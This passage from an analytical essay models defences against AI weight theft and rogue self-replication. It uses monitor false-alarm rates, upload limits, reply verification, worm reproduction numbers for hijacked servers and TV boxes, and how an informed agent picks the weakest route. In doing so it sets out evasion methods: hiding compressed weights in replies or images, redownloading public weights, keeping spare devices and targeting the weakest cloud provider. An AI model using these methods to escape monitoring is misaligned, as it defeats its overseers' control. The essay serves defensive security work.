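False alarms favour steps that legitimate users rarely take. Suppose a developer monitors a million sessions a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

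$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000 \text{ false alerts a day}$$

If a monitor raises about 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 21 people working eight-hour days. If the monitor flags 90% of escaping agents but the team can check only 100 alerts a day, chosen at random, the team will find about 9% of those agents.

Suppose that only 500 of those sessions touch the files that hold the weights, and that the developer puts an equally accurate monitor there. It raises one false alarm every two days, so the team can check every alert and finds 90% of the agents that take this step. Even if the developer accepted ten times as many false alarms in order to miss fewer agents, the team would have only five a day to check.

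### A closed model: limiting what can leave

Inside a developer's systems, the weights are also unusually large. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed taking advantage of this by limiting how much data can leave a data centre each day. Even an intruder who controlled every server inside could not send the weights out faster than the limit allows. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up 119 gigabytes, so sending them out at 1 gigabyte a day would take 119 days. This model's weights are already public, but those of a closed model the same size would take just as long.

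A limit of this kind doesn't detect anything. It lengthens the theft, which gives the monitors more chances. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an intruder who hides the data in a model's ordinary replies to accounts under the intruder's control. The theft takes

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

days, where $M$ is the size of the model, $c$ the fraction that remains after compression, $E$ the data sent to each user per day, $N$ the number of accounts and $s$ the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a constant chance $p$ of detecting the theft each day, it finishes undetected with probability $(1-p)^T$.

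For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters that sends only text, stealing the weights would take an estimated 6,000 days without compression and 188 days if the intruder can shrink them to a thirty-second of their size. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, the theft succeeds 0.25% of the time without compression and 83% with it. Raising the daily chance to 1% cuts the 83% to 15%. Sending images shortens the theft even more than compression does. If each user also receives one image a day, the outgoing data rise 51-fold and the 188 days shrink to less than four.

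How far an intruder can compress a frontier model is uncertain. Brown and colleagues report 16-fold compression with little loss, but they tested 1.15 bits per parameter, which is closer to 14-fold for a model stored at 16 bits. At that setting, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.6 points lower on a general knowledge test. A model with seven billion parameters, which they repaired with much less training, scored nine points lower after sevenfold compression. The figure of 100-fold and above is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of the compressed model's performance.

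The next table again uses the 119-gigabyte model and the limit of 1 gigabyte a day, with assumed detection rates. Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 17.5 gigabytes. At 0.58 bits, the level at which the smallest model lost eight points, it would take up about 8.8 gigabytes.

| Size of the file sent | Days needed | Undetected at 1% a day | Undetected at 3% a day | Undetected at 10% a day |
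|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB | 119 | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0004% |
| 17.5 GB | 17.5 | 84% | 59% | 16% |
| 8.8 GB | 8.8 | 92% | 76% | 40% |

Compression damages the model, so someone has to retrain it before it works well again. Retraining needs more computing power than running the model, so part of the difficulty moves to the next step. The calculation also assumes, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, that the risk of detection depends on how many days the transfer takes. If it depended on the amount of data sent, a tighter limit would give monitors more time to act on an alert but no extra chances to detect the transfer.

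### How tight a limit can be

A developer that serves customers can't set the limit on outgoing data below what those customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size, so a limit alone would stretch the theft of a model to roughly one day. One commenter put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, which gives a range from about two and a half hours to ten days. Another objected that someone would notice if every customer request failed for a whole day. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity, so one day is a worst case for the developer.

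The post accompanies *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), which proposes compressing customers' text so that the developer can lower the limit. Using a general language model as the compressor extends one day to five, and using versions tuned to particular topics extends it to ten. Having the model rewrite its answers tersely extends it to about 20. In the most extreme scheme, a small model outside the barrier asks a strong one inside it ten yes-or-no questions. This could extend one day to 250, but on harder tests the scheme solved only 7% to 38% of the problems the small model had got wrong.

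Another approach is to check the model's replies for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes rerunning replies on a separate trusted server and looking for words the model would have been unlikely to produce. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the data an intruder could hide to under 0.5% of the maximum. Stealing a terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the intruder first compressed the file sevenfold, 200 days would fall to 29.

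This gain does not multiply with the gain from compressing text, because the check limits how much an intruder can hide in each word and compression doesn't change the number of words. The false-alarm rate is unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give a rate below 1% in their abstract but about 0.01% in their main text, and *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, a later post, also gives about 0.01%. If the developer checked each of the million daily sessions once, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alerts a day and the second about 100. The method tests whether the model produced a reply, so it would not flag a model that revealed its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, which matters particularly for rogue replication.

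Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound data in May 2025, according to its report *Activating ASL3 protections*. Its systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. To set the limits, the company had to work out how data left its systems, which also improved its detection and response.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, would keep the weights in enclaves whose hardware caps outgoing data "even if attempts go undetected". In the chain model, the cap still works when the miss rate is one. The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and the draft says a developer needs other controls where that isn't true. The draft also sends larger transfers out on encrypted physical media, which creates a second branch that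 the network cap doesn't cover. It mentions models that try to copy themselves out, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

A cap on bulk transfers does little against an attacker who reconstructs a model from its answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists this as a separate way to lose a model. The method has had limited success so far. Brown and colleagues note that researchers have used it to recover one layer of a model exactly, and that models trained on another model's answers usually perform much worse than the original.

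### An open-weight model on hijacked servers

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or limit its copying. Guan and colleagues call central controls such as refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that runs its own model.

Limits on outgoing data look promising here too, since moving 119 gigabytes from one hijacked server to the next is conspicuous. But as Zhou and Freeman point out, an AI worm could instead download the weights again from a public library, so completing the cut set also requires a limit on downloads. Many companies could impose both limits on servers that have no reason to fetch a model, but could hardly do so on the ones their AI teams use.

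Suppose each copy makes 1.8 others on average before someone removes it. To bring this reproduction number below 1, so that the number of copies shrinks, defenders have to catch more than 44% of new copies before they spread. If cloud companies host 60% of the hijacked machines and catch half of the copies on them that early, the reproduction number only falls to 1.26. If they host 40%, even perfect checks leave it at 1.08. Monitoring more machines can therefore help more than improving the checks on machines already monitored. Either patching that halves the number of machines a copy can break into or intrusion detection that halves a copy's lifetime brings the reproduction number down to 0.9.

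The false-alarm arithmetic suggests that a cloud company could most easily recognise an unauthorised model server on a hijacked machine, where it could compare the load with the customer's history. A server that has handled invoices for two years and suddenly starts to run a language model should stand out, whereas a rogue model on a newly rented machine looks like ordinary business. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether hijacked machines are in fact easier to spot.

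Monitoring is also more useful on some machines than on others. In Guan and colleagues' design, machines with graphics processors do the reasoning for copies on weaker devices. If one such machine serves nine others, finding it disables ten copies until they reach another machine that can do their reasoning, while finding one of the nine removes only the copy on that device.

### A small model on home devices

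Zhou and Freeman warn that a population of copies on household devices would have no central point to shut off. In their test, however, a single model was split across 15 TV boxes, each holding a different part. The group is therefore an AND node, and losing any one box stops it.

Assume that a box stays infected for 60 days on average and that losses are independent. The first of 15 then drops out after four days:

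$$\frac{60}{15} = 4 \text{ days}$$

If a working group creates another group every three days, the reproduction number is about 1.3. If manufacturer updates or warnings from internet providers halve the time a box stays infected, the reproduction number falls to 0.67.

That result is fragile because an agent could keep spare devices. A group that starts with 20 devices and needs 15 survives until it loses the sixth, which takes almost 21 days on average. The reproduction number rises to 6.9, and defenders would have to clean a device within about nine days on average to stop the growth. Zhou and Freeman did not test whether an agent could manage spares.

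Splitting the model also weakens a limit on outgoing data. If a 15-gigabyte file is split evenly across 15 boxes, each box sends only 1 gigabyte. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day per household then delays the next copy by one day instead of 15. The limit causes no delay if the new boxes can download their parts from a public model library.

### The three cases side by side

The table compares one improvement of each kind. The closed-model column assumes that the transfer takes ten days, that the developer has a 10% chance each day of detecting and stopping it, and that the AI afterwards has a 40% chance of renting suitable machines and a 10% chance of hijacking them. It then compares four changes: the developer doubles the daily detection rate, the developer halves the limit, cloud companies halve the success rate for renting, or better security at possible targets halves the success rate for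 hijacking. The other two columns use the inputs given above, without spare devices.

| Improvement | Closed model: chance of a working copy outside | Hijacked servers: reproduction number | Home devices: reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Better monitoring by the developer | 4.9% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Tighter limit on outgoing data | 5.6% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Checks by cloud companies | 9.8% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
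| Patching and intrusion detection at targets | 15% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

For the closed model, monitoring and limits lower the risk most because they act on a step that every route shares and that lasts for days. The two are nearly interchangeable, since doubling the daily detection rate $p$ has almost the same effect on the chance of going undetected, $(1-p)^T$, as doubling the number of days $T$.

The ranking depends on how good detection already is. With a daily detection rate of 1% instead of 10%, the starting risk is 42%. Doubling the detection rate or halving the transfer limit lowers the risk only to 38%, while checks by cloud companies lower it to 25%. A developer with weak detection would have to tighten the limit about tenfold, so that a transfer takes 100 days, to lower the risk to 17%.

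The limit in the other two columns covers only outgoing data. If defenders also blocked downloads of the weights on the hijacked servers, the reproduction number there would fall close to zero, because a copy that lasts a few hours can't finish a transfer that takes months.

### Do the late steps depend on cloud companies?

According to one practitioner's threat matrix for rogue agents, only cloud companies can see where an agent is running and shut it down once it has left its developer's systems. The matrix therefore recommends that AI developers agree procedures with these companies in advance and practise them.

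Added monitoring by cloud companies lowers the risk most when the AI is a stolen frontier model, since few others have the hardware to run one. It helps only partly with hijacked servers, because a cloud company can disconnect only the machines it hosts. Only the owner can unplug a server in an office basement, and the owner often knows better what that server normally does.

For home devices, internet providers and manufacturers are in the position that cloud companies hold elsewhere. Cloud companies could still help by switching off a server that directs the copying, like the one in Zhou and Freeman's spreading test. They could also matter because a population that began on TV boxes might move to better hardware that they run. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports the company's warning that future systems could target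 processors in data centres, though its experiments did not demonstrate this.

### When the agent chooses the route

These comparisons hold the agent's behaviour fixed. Against an agent that knows the defences, only the success rate of its best route counts.

Suppose three routes succeed 40%, 20% and 5% of the time, and the defender can make only three improvements, each of which halves one route's success rate.

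| Where the improvements go | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Risk from an informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| All three on route 1 | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Two on route 1, one on route 2 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The second and third improvements to route 1 are wasted if route 2 stays at 20%. The defender does best by improving whichever route is currently most likely to work, until the agent's overall chance of success is equal across the leading routes, even if their miss rates differ. The rule is the opposite within a single chain, where an extra percentage point of detection lowers the risk most at the best-monitored step. Route 3 needs no extra monitoring because it is already hard.

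Equalising miss rates across branches is harder when different organisations guard them. If nine of ten cloud companies miss 10% of rogue accounts and the tenth misses 80%, the average miss rate is 17%, but an agent that knows which company is weakest will choose it and get through 80% of the time. If all ten missed 40%, the average would be more than twice as high, but the informed agent's chance of getting through would be halved.

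Against an agent that picks a company at random, the uneven market is safer. The even one becomes safer if the chance that the agent knows the weak company is above about 37%:

$$0.80\,w + 0.17\,(1-w) = 0.40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.37$$

A single agent making its first attempt might well fall below that. If agents shared what they found, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did, only one of them would need to discover the tenth company.
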